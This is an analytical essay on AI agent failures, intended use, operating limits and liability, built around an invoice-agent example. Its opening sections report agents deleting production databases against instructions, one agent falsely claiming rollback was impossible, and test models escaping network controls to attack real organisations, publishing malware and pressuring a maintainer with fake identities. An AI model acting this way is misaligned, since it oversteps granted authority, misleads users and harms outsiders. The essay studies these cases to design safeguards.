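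PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning its customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping these businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway eventually recovered the data. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* puts the disruption at more than 30 hours, and ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore the data.

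When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane calls this a confession, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details the chatbot provides. A language model asked why it did something produces a plausible explanation that may not match the real cause.

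The agent's actions are better evidence. PocketOS had not asked for any deletion and had created the token for another purpose, so the agent would have exceeded its authority even if it had guessed right and destroyed only test data. If its explanation is correct, incompetence turned a limited overreach into a disaster.

### Replit, July 2025

Nine months earlier, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit. Replit is a platform for "vibe coding", in which people build software by telling an AI what they want. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation advertised a rollback function that would return an app, including its database, to an earlier state.

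Lemkin built the app entirely on Replit and kept the data in Replit's database, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog. The agent's access to the live data therefore came with the product, unlike the invoice agent's access to the bank, which the owner of the building firm sets up by giving it a password.

The task was to build the app's user interface for a database of business contacts. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). Around the ninth day, Lemkin also ordered a freeze on all changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent still deleted the live database, wiping out records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

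The freeze was an instruction to the agent and evidently did not lock the database. The agent also had no separate copy of the database where it could work without touching the live records. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company introduced fixes, including separate databases and safer rollback, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*.

The agent exceeded its authority when it deleted the database during a freeze. It also showed a lack of competence. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry records that the agent wrongly told Lemkin a rollback was impossible, and The Stack observes that he seems to have believed it. Replit recovered the data, but the wrong answer could have done lasting harm by itself if Lemkin had given up on the data.

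Lemkin had some warning. In a post that Geeks Around Globe reproduces, he complained that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes", and Tom's Hardware lists earlier complaints about unrequested changes, overwritten code and invented data. Giving such an agent access to valuable records was risky, but continuing to use a product that works badly is not misuse unless the provider has told customers to stop when they notice the fault.

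### Models that entered real systems during tests

In 2026, testers measuring the hacking ability of several AI models asked them to break into a simulated target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Attacking was therefore the task, but the models attacked real systems, organisations and people that had nothing to do with the test.

Models that OpenAI was testing bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet. In July they broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were mainly looking for solutions to their test tasks. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards for the test and was not monitoring the models' reasoning. It calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

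The tasks themselves contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. One hesitated, then continued after another agent posted an approval it had no right to give. Others refused to take part.

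Anthropic's tests went wrong differently. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where to look for the flag. Three models responded in three ways:

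- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model also broke into a real system, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

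Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It changed its mind after re-running the models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence to justify continuing. It also regrets having made strong claims about the models' beliefs based on the models' own accounts of them. It disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in the same reassessment.

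For a cybersecurity test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that went beyond the test, which agents took in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

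UK AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not seemed necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the information they needed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

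These incidents happened during authorised tests, which are best seen as intended use under special conditions rather than as misuse or abuse. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their own models, and AISI had switched off the filters as a trusted partner of the developers. ISO expects designers to look for hazards in every phase of a machine's life, and testing before release is one phase of a model's life. The special conditions are like those for a fitter setting up a press, who may have to run it with the guard off but then needs other protection. The press still must not start by itself.

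The substitute protection was inadequate in all these tests. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together different failures that shared a lack of monitoring. The testers' mistakes explain how the models could reach real systems or why nobody stopped them in time, but much less about why an agent would invent people to deceive a volunteer.

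In most of these cases, the agents acted beyond their authority. The case of Opus 4.7 is less clear. Its instructions were to find the flag and didn't specify where it could look, so its attack partly resembles carrying out a reasonable instruction by an unwanted method. A human security tester would have asked whether the real company had agreed to the attack.

The number of attacks in these tests is a poor guide to how often agents do such things in ordinary work, because the testers had ordered an attack and removed protections that customers normally have. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public product could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on the same test more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and the automatic checker in Claude Code would have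 blocked two of them. These are the companies' own estimates.

Providers also cannot assume that newer models will be free of the problem. In simulations, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, while Mythos 5 did so roughly 80% of the time. But UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than two of its predecessors did.

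The pattern also appears outside hacking tests. During a routine task, the agent at PocketOS met an obstacle, searched for a key and used it for something the owner had never intended. Anthropic (2026) cites another agent that proposed a change to a software library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a change of mind.

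### What did the user do differently from what the provider had said?

To distinguish an agent's failure from a user's misuse, an investigator can ask how the user departed from what the provider had said. The answer has to identify a specific act by the user and the specific statement it departed from, so "the user was careless" is not enough. The provider must also have made that statement before the incident, where the user could reasonably be expected to find it.

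If nobody departed from the intended use, the harm came from that use. When someone did depart from it, the investigator still has to ask whether the harm would have happened anyway, since a user who ignored much of the manual may still have been harmed by an unrelated fault.

In the following invented cases the provider sells the invoice agent for bookkeeping and payments:

| What happened | What the provider had said | Result |
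|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the ledger to clear up a mismatch | Nothing that the owner ignored | Harm in intended use |
| The agent empties the account, to which the owner gave it full access | The setup page recommended full access | Harm in intended use |
| The agent empties the account, to which the owner gave it full access | The setup page told users to grant read-only access and offered a button for it | Foreseeable misuse |
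| The owner gave full access to the account, and the agent deletes the ledger | The setup page told users to grant read-only access to the account | Harm in intended use, because the bank access played no part |

By this test, both commercial deletions were cases of harm during intended use. Crane was using Cursor for programming, with a leading model and written safety rules, and nothing in the accounts suggests that PocketOS ignored a condition set by Cursor. Lemkin was using an app-building platform to build an app, and neither he nor Crane had turned off a safeguard.

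When several companies supply parts of the system, the investigator has to ask whether the user followed each company's instructions. A user can follow the agent provider's instructions exactly and still ignore a clear warning from the company that stores the data. If the user ignored one company's instructions, that does not excuse another company for harm caused by its own product.

The test has two weaknesses. First, it doesn't settle cases where the provider has said nothing relevant. For those cases, Guide 51 offers generally understood patterns of usage as a fallback. Programmers do leave access tokens in project files, for example, so a provider should expect them there even if it has said nothing about them. Second, the test could reward a provider for filling its manual with prohibitions. The European Commission's view of fine print can apply here too, so a prohibition that contradicts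 the advertising would not count.

How the agent failed also does not determine whether the user misused it. An agent can exceed its authority even when the user has not misused it. A user who breaks a condition of use does not authorise everything the agent does next, so both can be at fault in the same incident.

### Are careless access rights the user's mistake?

The common reply is that an agent can destroy only what someone has let it reach. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* faults PocketOS for using the agent on live infrastructure instead of only in a test environment. The Freedom of the Press Foundation likewise partly attributes the loss to a decision to give the agent access to production code.

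If Crane's account is accurate, PocketOS made no such decision, because the agent was working in the test environment and got out of it by using a token that somebody had stored for another purpose. The criticism would then apply to how PocketOS stored its tokens, a much more ordinary lapse.

The reply also confuses what made the damage possible with what caused it. An office manager who leaves the key to the safe in an unlocked drawer has been careless, but the cleaner still shouldn't open the safe. Access rights determine how much an agent can destroy, and narrowing them is the best way to limit the damage, but they don't explain why an agent with a routine task would delete anything.

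The reply that the user gave the agent too much access holds if the provider had clearly told users what the access allowed, users could have chosen a narrower option with reasonable effort, and the harm came through the extra access. For example, an owner misuses an invoice agent by giving it the administrator's password for the bank when the setup page warned against this and offered read-only access instead. The provider still has to design for this misuse because it is foreseeable.

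PocketOS meets only the last of these conditions. Railway had not warned that the token could delete data, and it offered no token with narrower permissions. The reply is stronger on the backups. Railway's documentation disclosed that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, so a careful reader would have kept a recent copy elsewhere. Crane objects that Railway buried this fact while marketing the backups as protection for data. The lack of another copy made the loss much worse for the company and its customers, though it did not cause the deletion.

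Lemkin's case supports the reply less, because Replit had chosen to let its agent reach the live database. A user who wanted the agent's help with the app could have exported a copy of the records, which would have been wise once the agent had ignored earlier freezes. The copy would have limited the damage, but it would not have stopped the agent from breaking the next freeze.

The reply is strongest against the expert testers. AISI knew it was giving capable models an open internet connection, and it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. Willison was surprised that AISI ran the agents without any network restrictions. AISI has since accepted that containment should not rely on a model's behaviour to keep it within its boundaries. It is fair to expect a government laboratory to know this and build the barriers itself, but the owner of a building firm has only a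 setup page to go by and depends on the provider to have built them.

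## Writing down an agent's limits of use

A provider has to decide where to put barriers in an agent before it can build them. A machine manufacturer makes this decision when it sets the machine's limits, before it looks for hazards. The equivalent for an agent would be a written statement of the tasks, users, tools, places and times that the provider intends the agent for and has assessed it for.

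An agent for "all your office work" seems to have no limits of use, since nobody can list its tasks in advance. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin et al., 2025) points out that an agent may take an "indefinite set of actions", which makes it much harder to predict and test than traditional software.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that nobody can properly evaluate the risks of a general AI model without a defined operating envelope, because the model has too many possible applications. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design under specific requirements and have no procedure for "generic" vehicles. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use. An agent provider could never finish these assessments if every request counted as a new use.

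### Does ISO's method stop at open-ended agents?

ISO seems to concede the objection in ISO/TR 22100-5, a short technical report from 2021 on applying ISO 12100 to machines that use machine learning. The report excludes AI "designed to act beyond specified limits" with possibly unpredictable effects. ISO still lists the 2021 edition as the published version.

But ISO's own examples include machines that choose their own steps. One is an automatic laser cutter that lifts finished parts out of a metal sheet. The parts come in almost endless shapes, so the machine chooses which of its more than 2,500 suction cups and 180 pins to use. If a part sticks, the machine keeps trying until the part comes free. Nobody listed these attempts in advance, yet ISO finds no additional hazard, because guards keep people away from the cutting table whatever the machine tries.

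The other example is a driverless factory truck. Without AI, the truck follows fixed routes that are mostly separate from people. With AI, it chooses its own route and speed and may drive through areas where people work. ISO uses the same groups of limits for both trucks but fills them in differently. The AI truck's movements vary within a fixed boundary and its speed within fixed limits. Because nobody can determine in advance where it will meet people, sensors that slow or stop the truck replace fixed guards. ISO concludes that its method can completely address the risks of AI in machinery, provided the manufacturer specifies such boundaries.

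The exclusion therefore applies to AI that has no boundary, but a provider can give an agent one by limiting what it can access instead of what people can ask of it. However the owner of the building firm phrases a request, an agent that can only read one mailbox and draft payments from one account can do only limited damage. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive only if the user has enabled a tool for Drive, or has supplied login details along with a browser or code tool.

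### From machinery limits to agent limits

ISO's four groups of limits translate to agents roughly as follows:

| Group | For a machine | For an agent | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use limits | Intended use, foreseeable misuse, operators, bystanders | Tasks and user groups | Supplier invoices only, for the owner and the bookkeeper |
| Space limits | Range of movement, room for people | Tools, accounts and data | One mailbox, the purchase ledger, one bank account |
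| Time limits | Lifetime, service intervals | Length of a run, time without supervision | 24 hours unattended |
| Other limits | Materials, weather | Spending and irreversible actions | €5,000 per payment, no deletions |

A provider can set an agent's use limits by writing down its goal and constraints, without listing every task. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for organisations that deploy agents, considers an agent suitable when people can define these two things without specifying every step. *Don't Make Models Guess* (2026) contrasts general-purpose agents, which get broad tools for an open-ended set of tasks, with agents for a single field, such as an airline agent that can only look up tickets and issue refunds. The invoice agent can have equally narrow tools and still decide for itself how to settle a disputed delivery.

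Use limits also cover bystanders. For the invoice agent, these include suppliers and the employees whose wages come from the same account. Khlaaf's template for AI risk assessments also includes the people the data describes.

**Space limits** have the most effect on how much damage an agent can do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, distinguishes agents confined to an isolated environment from those that can reach a company's internal systems or outside services. It also distinguishes read access from write access. An agent that can only read a ledger cannot corrupt it, but it might leak what it has read.

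**Time limits** apply least directly to agents, because software has no parts that wear out. For an agent, the limit that matters is how long it runs without anyone looking. Hours may be the wrong unit, since the agent at PocketOS destroyed a database in nine seconds. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps at most before a person intervened.

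Other limits cover spending and irreversible actions. The World Economic Forum suggests capping an agent's running costs, and a provider can cap payments the same way. The Forum also recommends a register of consequential actions that records whether each one is reversible, which check it needs and who approves it.

IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review them. The agent handles about 60% of requests on its own, such as password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to act. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The account is the company's own and includes no error rates, but it shows that a firm can set limits based on the consequences of an agent's actions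 without predicting every request.

A limit also needs something to enforce it. ISO's 2025 draft defines a limiting device as one that prevents a machine from exceeding a designed limit, such as a maximum load or speed. A daily maximum set at the bank does this for an agent. Writing the limit into the agent's instructions doesn't prevent the agent from exceeding it, and IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" such instructions. Software can enforce limits on accounts, hours and spending fairly well. Task limits are harder to enforce, because access to the mailbox that holds the invoices may also give the agent access to forty job applications.

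### Operating zones for farm machines and cars

Makers of autonomous farm machinery and self-driving cars already write limits for machines that choose their own movements. A farm machinery standard, whose scope BSI publishes, covers systems that keep a machine inside its operating zone, including under foreseeable misuse. It does not cover the zone itself, so someone still has to set the boundary. In *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) start from the use case, such as threshing or seeding, and derive other parts of the domain description from it.

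The agent provider and the building firm could divide the work of setting an agent's limits in the same way. The provider would build the permission system, and the firm would choose the accounts. A farmer can see where the field ends, but the founder of PocketOS could not tell from an access token that it allowed deletions. The provider should therefore start with narrow permissions and explain in plain words what each wider one allows.

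The equivalent of the operating zone for cars is the operational design domain, the conditions under which an automated driving system is designed to work. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* gives two reasons for restricting it. The car may not perceive its surroundings well enough, for example when low sun shines into a camera, or it may not be able to act reliably, for example because it takes too long to stop. The invoice agent has both problems, since it may misread a handwritten delivery note and may be unable to get a payment back.

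The domain can grow with experience. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, gives the example of a slow autonomous taxi confined to a thoroughly tested area, and says engineers can add operating conditions as new tests verify that the system is safe. An agent provider could start by limiting the agent to suppliers the firm has paid before and add new ones later.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies operational design domains to AI agents. In its example, a robot could navigate a crowded hospital corridor but may not do so at certain hours. Once the robot leaves its domain, all later safety guarantees lapse, however capable it is. A planned response should then bring it to a safe state. By the same logic, an invoice agent might prepare a good tax return, but no assessment would cover that work. For that agent, a safe state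 usually means holding the doubtful item and telling the owner.

An agent's limits also have to be worded precisely, as they are for cars. ASAM, which develops standards for vehicle testing, requires a description of the domain that people and machines can both read and that testers can measure and verify. "Routine invoices" doesn't meet this requirement, but "invoices up to €5,000 from suppliers the firm has paid before" does, because software can check both conditions.

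### Why an autonomy level is not enough

A provider might prefer to state a single autonomy level. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five, according to the user's role:

1. As an operator, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
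4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for a consequential action.
5. As an observer, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. It cites the levels of driving automation as evidence that such a scale can support regulation. A car's level, however, is specified together with a design domain, the conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself. Two cars at the same level can therefore be different products if one is designed for dry motorways and the other for snowy cities.

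An agent's autonomy level is a poor measure of how much damage it could do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes an agent that runs continuously without supervision but is nearly harmless because it can only use a calculator. An agent that consults its user often could still empty an account after one misunderstood answer. IMDA also assesses an agent's range of actions separately from its autonomy.

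A level number can also mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several published scales. On one, level 3 means that the AI and the person are equal collaborators, while on another it means that the agent takes the initiative and the user acts as a consultant. A statement of limits should therefore describe the user's role in words.

Foreseeable misuse can also change an agent's level of autonomy. An owner who confirms every payment without reading it moves a level 4 agent close to level 5, even though no setting has changed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* leaves open how to prevent this rubber-stamping. Until someone solves the problem, a provider should assess the agent both at the level it was designed for and at the level it will reach with a careless user.

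The essay also proposes that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate would apply to one combination of model, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it after changing any of them. A statement of limits should also expire when any of them changes.

### What widens an agent's reach

Stein's study of agent tools identifies five attributes of tools that expand what agents can do:

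- they change things instead of only reading or analysing them;
- they work in open environments, such as the whole web, instead of through one program;
- they serve tasks with higher stakes;
- people use them in many fields and countries;
- AI helped to write them.

Stein found that general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. Of these general-purpose downloads, 94% were of tools that can act. The number of public tool packages that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. These counts exclude private tools.

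This trend makes it harder to limit an agent through its list of tools. A tool that transfers money from one account has an obvious purpose and risk, but IMDA notes that an agent with access to a computer and browser can take any action that a person could take with them. Many tools also overlap in what they do. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) recommends assessing what an agent is able to do, such as make payments or run code, instead of going through its tools one by one.

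The provider of an agent with a browser has to limit which accounts the agent can use. The building firm could give the agent its own browser profile and a separate bank login that can draft payments but not release them. IMDA similarly recommends dedicated credentials for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can automate everyday work, and several narrow agents instead of one "all-powerful" agent. Without a login that can release payments, the agent cannot pay anyone from the firm's account. The browser is still not safe, since the agent can read planted instructions or post private data on a website.

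An agent's limits have to apply to every tool it uses, including those it makes itself, because an agent that can write code may build a tool that no one listed. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new tool packages in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026.

### A worked example: payments to the wrong payee

Written limits allow a provider to calculate how much risk remains. Suppose the invoice agent makes 500 payments a month averaging €800, and sends 1 in 1,000 to the wrong payee. If the firm never recovers the money, the expected loss is:

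500 × 1/1,000 × €800 = €400 a month

The provider is considering two safeguards. One is an approval prompt before every payment. An attentive owner catches 90% of the errors, which leaves €40. An owner who confirms out of habit catches 10%, which leaves €360.

The other safeguard is a delay on payments to new payees. These payments account for 80% of the errors, or €320 of the expected loss, and the delay allows the firm to recover 95% of that. The remaining loss is €96, with €16 from new payees and €80 from payees already on the list. This loss is the same for both owners, as long as the checks during the delay don't depend on the owner.

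| Safeguard | Attentive owner | Owner who confirms out of habit |
|---|---|---|
| None | €400 | €400 |
| Approval of every payment | €40 | €360 |
| Delay for new payees | €96 | €96 |
| Both | €9.60 | €86.40 |

The last row assumes that the owner catches the same share of the errors that the delay misses.

A provider that considers only intended use will choose the approval prompt, because €40 is less than €96. If it also counts foreseeable misuse, the delay is the better choice. The prompt has a lower expected loss than the delay only if the owner is attentive for more than 82.5% of the payments. That is unlikely, because the owner will see an average of 999 correct payments for every wrong one. The professional testers in Anthropic's experiment behaved much more like the careless owner than the attentive one.

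Even an attentive owner might prefer the delay. If a careful check takes 20 seconds, 500 checks take almost three hours a month and save €56 more than the delay would, or about €20 per hour of the owner's time. Using both safeguards gives the lowest loss, but the provider should not count on the prompt for much of the reduction.

The result depends on how the firm checks for errors during the delay. If the only check is an email asking the owner to look again, an owner who confirms out of habit might notice 10% of the errors in payments to new payees. The delay would then leave €368, which is worse than the prompt. To catch 95% of them, the software could compare the account holder's name with the supplier's and ask the supplier for confirmation, using contact details already on file.

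These figures are invented, and a provider would have to replace them with figures from its own records. ISO requires designers to document how uncertain such data are. The 80% is especially uncertain because a delay for new payees will prevent very little if the agent mostly confuses two existing suppliers.

The expected loss is an average, so it also hides the worst case. Suppose one of the 500 payments is €60,000 for a roof. It adds only €60 to the expected loss, but sending it to a stranger could bankrupt the firm. The agent therefore also needs a limit on the size of each payment. The owner would release larger sums personally at the bank, and would probably be attentive because this happens so rarely.

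### A model statement

The statement below is for the invoice agent when it is advertised for a narrow set of uses. The right-hand column shows what enforces each limit, so that readers can distinguish limits that prevent an action from those that only ask for it to be avoided.

| Item | Limits of use | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Checks supplier invoices against orders and delivery notes, enters them in the books, writes to suppliers about differences, and pays. Not for wages, tax returns or choosing job applicants. | Instructions; the agent refuses excluded tasks |
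| Users | The owner and staff who already make payments. They need no training in accounting or AI. | Personal logins |
| Accounts and data | Reads the invoice mailbox. Adds entries to the purchase ledger but cannot delete them. Pays from a separate account that holds no money for wages. | Permissions in each system |
| Tools | No web browser and no running of code. The owner must approve new tools. | Agent software |
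| Time | Up to 24 hours without a person. After that, the agent prepares payments but makes none. | Payment software |
| Spending | €5,000 per payment and €40,000 per day. | Bank |
| New or changed bank details | Payment waits three working days for a name check and confirmation from the supplier. | Payment software |
| At a limit | Holds the item, continues with the others and messages the owner. | Agent and payment software |
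| Foreseeable misuse assessed | Confirming payments unread, granting wider bank access, leaving the agent alone over a holiday. | The limits above |
| Evidence | 1 in 1,000 payments went to the wrong payee in tests. Expected loss with the delay is €96 a month for 500 payments averaging €800. | Dated test report |
| Expiry | A new model, tool or account ends the assessment. | Payments stop until the provider has reassessed the agent |

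The World Economic Forum proposes a longer document with seven sections, which the organisation deploying an agent would complete with help from the developers. It includes a "misuse boundary statement" that specifies which conditions put the deployment outside its intended use. A small building firm lacks the lawyers and risk managers that a large company can assign to this work, so the agent provider should write the statement and leave the owner only a few choices, such as the spending limits.

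An agent can still do harm while staying within every limit in the table. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked to "plan my day efficiently" and cancels a doctor's appointment and family events to improve its productivity figures. A limit on tools would not have helped, because the agent had access to the calendar and could reasonably move appointments. The invoice agent could pay a correct €3,000 invoice from a supplier whose work the foreman is disputing, and the firm would lose its bargaining position.

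Limiting each agent separately also does not limit what several agents do together. If the firm runs three agents with a daily maximum of €40,000 each, they can spend €120,000 in a day. The World Economic Forum treats agents that work together as one system for this reason. But the firm may have bought its agents from three providers, none of which knows about the others. A maximum on the bank account would work better than one for each agent.

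Harm from disclosing information is the hardest to limit. The invoice agent has to read prices and write to suppliers, so it could tell one supplier what another charges. The provider can restrict which files the agent reads and whom it writes to, but it cannot set a limit in euros on the harm a single sentence could do.

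## Who bears the loss when an advertised task goes wrong

Suppose the invoice agent misreads a roofing supplier's bill and pays €11,000 instead of €1,100. The supplier goes bankrupt the next day, so the extra €9,900 is lost. The provider advertises the agent for paying invoices, and the owner of the building firm followed the instructions. The firm will bear the loss unless it has a claim against someone else.

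### From the advertisement to the bill

The case for making the provider pay is a short argument:

1. By advertising an agent for a task, the provider invites customers to hand that task over.
2. A use that the provider invites is an intended use.
3. Harm in intended use is the maker's to prevent or pay for.

EU law on AI already treats an advertised use as an intended one, because advertising helps define a system's intended purpose. It is less clear how wide a range of uses an advertisement covers, and whether a duty to prevent harm includes a duty to pay for harm that occurs.

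To prevent accidents, machinery safety requires manufacturers to reduce the risks of intended use, but its method allows a tolerable risk to remain and does not determine who pays when that risk leads to an accident. In the worked example of payments to the wrong payee, a good safeguard still left an expected loss of €96 a month. If the provider has done everything reasonable to prevent errors, making it pay for that loss needs a separate justification.

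There are good reasons to make the provider pay anyway. It knows the error rate and can add the cost to its price, and paying for errors gives it a reason to reduce them. One large error could ruin a small firm but not a provider with thousands of customers. But firms with small bills would subsidise firms with large ones, and customers might check less if the provider covered their losses. A cap on compensation per payment would reduce both problems.

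The argument is therefore strong where the provider could reasonably have prevented the harm. For the remaining risk, it supports a default rule that the provider and customer may openly change. People outside their contract, such as suppliers, never agreed to carry that risk. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence law, which makes people pay only for carelessness, is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. Negligence law is probably inadequate here, because an injured outsider would get nothing whenever everyone had been careful.

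### Does control over access shift the loss?

A provider can reply that it advertised only the task, and that the customer decided what the agent could access. The consultant Brinsa (2026) makes a similar point in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* about PocketOS, where the coding agent broke its written rules but used only the access it had been given.

But inviting someone to hand over a task also means inviting them to grant the access it needs. The invoice agent cannot pay anyone without access to a bank account, and the €9,900 left through that account. The reply is much stronger when the harm comes through access the task did not need.

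Even when the task was advertised, the advertisement may only justify dividing the loss between the developer and the company running the agent. In one of Brinsa's examples, a user asks for a draft reply to a complaint, and the agent sends out private information. The leak required both the company's decision to connect the agent to customer records and outgoing email and the developer's decision to have it send messages without confirmation.

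Customers may also lack the right to grant the access a provider asks for. Perplexity AI's shopping agent logged into users' Amazon accounts at their request. In March 2026 a US federal court temporarily blocked this because the users' permission was not enough without Amazon's authorisation. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, reports that the case had reached a federal appeals court by June.

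### Can businesses settle it by contract?

Two companies may agree that the customer will bear the cost of errors in return for a lower price. A firm with good insurance and careful bookkeepers might prefer this arrangement, and there is little reason to forbid the agreement if the firm knows what it is accepting and has alternatives.

Such an agreement cannot bind people who did not sign it. PYMNTS reports that Frankfurt Kurnit also expects that courts may scrutinise disclaimers by a party that designed or controlled the agent in practice.

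Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model sales law that nearly all US states have adopted, a factual claim in an advertisement for goods can become a binding promise, called an express warranty. A general disclaimer that contradicts this promise does not cancel it. Vague praise, such as calling an agent "a new colleague", is not a warranty, but a court can test the claim that an agent "stops payments to unknown accounts". It is unsettled how far these rules apply to software that customers rent online.

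Small firms seldom negotiate the terms. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter liability, complains that AI developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies with little ability to test or fix the underlying model. The institute gives no figures, but it is right that a building firm cannot repair a model.

The provider should be able to shift the €9,900 loss to the firm by stating next to the price that customers bear the cost of wrong payments. The firm's owner could then compare offers or buy insurance. A clause deep in the terms of service gives the owner no such choice, and it would let the provider profit from advertising a task without bearing the loss when it goes wrong.

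### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost, since this gives that party a reason to prevent it. Providers can use this idea to argue that the owner should bear the loss even when the task was advertised, because the owner knows the suppliers and can check a payment in a few seconds.

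In the worked example of wrong payees, a delay on payments to new payees saved €304 a month. If the delay costs the provider €200,000 to build and there are 5,000 customers, that is €40 per customer, or about €3.30 a month over the first year. An attentive owner would save €360 a month but spend almost three hours on the checks, which costs €111 at €40 an hour. On these rough figures, preventing one euro of loss costs the owner about 31 cents and the provider about 1 cent.

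These figures are invented and leave out the cost of running the delay. But even if the provider's costs were ten times higher, it could still prevent the loss for less than the owners could, because it builds a safeguard once for everyone, while each owner has to stay alert every day.

Other errors are easier for the owner to prevent. Only someone at the firm knows that the foreman is disputing a delivery, for example, and telling the agent takes a minute. Sometimes prevention is easiest for a third company, such as a bank that can compare a payee's name with the account holder's.

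How easily an owner can take precautions also depends on the product. An owner can grant read-only access with one click if the provider offers a button for it, but may have no way to do so otherwise. A provider that has made it hard for customers to be careful should not be able to avoid paying for a loss because they weren't.

### The rule that a principal answers for an agent

Under long-established law, when one person acts as an agent for another, the principal is generally bound by what the agent does within the authority the principal has given, or appears to outsiders to have given. Employers must also pay for harm their employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, sometimes even when the employees disobeyed instructions.

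In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, companies could escape liability for mistakes by replacing employees with software. After its chatbot promised a passenger a discount, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost.

By this rule, the building firm, as deployer, answers to a supplier whose invoice the agent fails to pay. The rule concerns what the firm owes to outsiders and does not prevent it from recovering the money. A principal can dismiss a careless human agent and may be able to claim compensation from them. Software has no money, so the firm has to claim against the provider, much as a firm might complain to a staffing agency that sent an incompetent bookkeeper.

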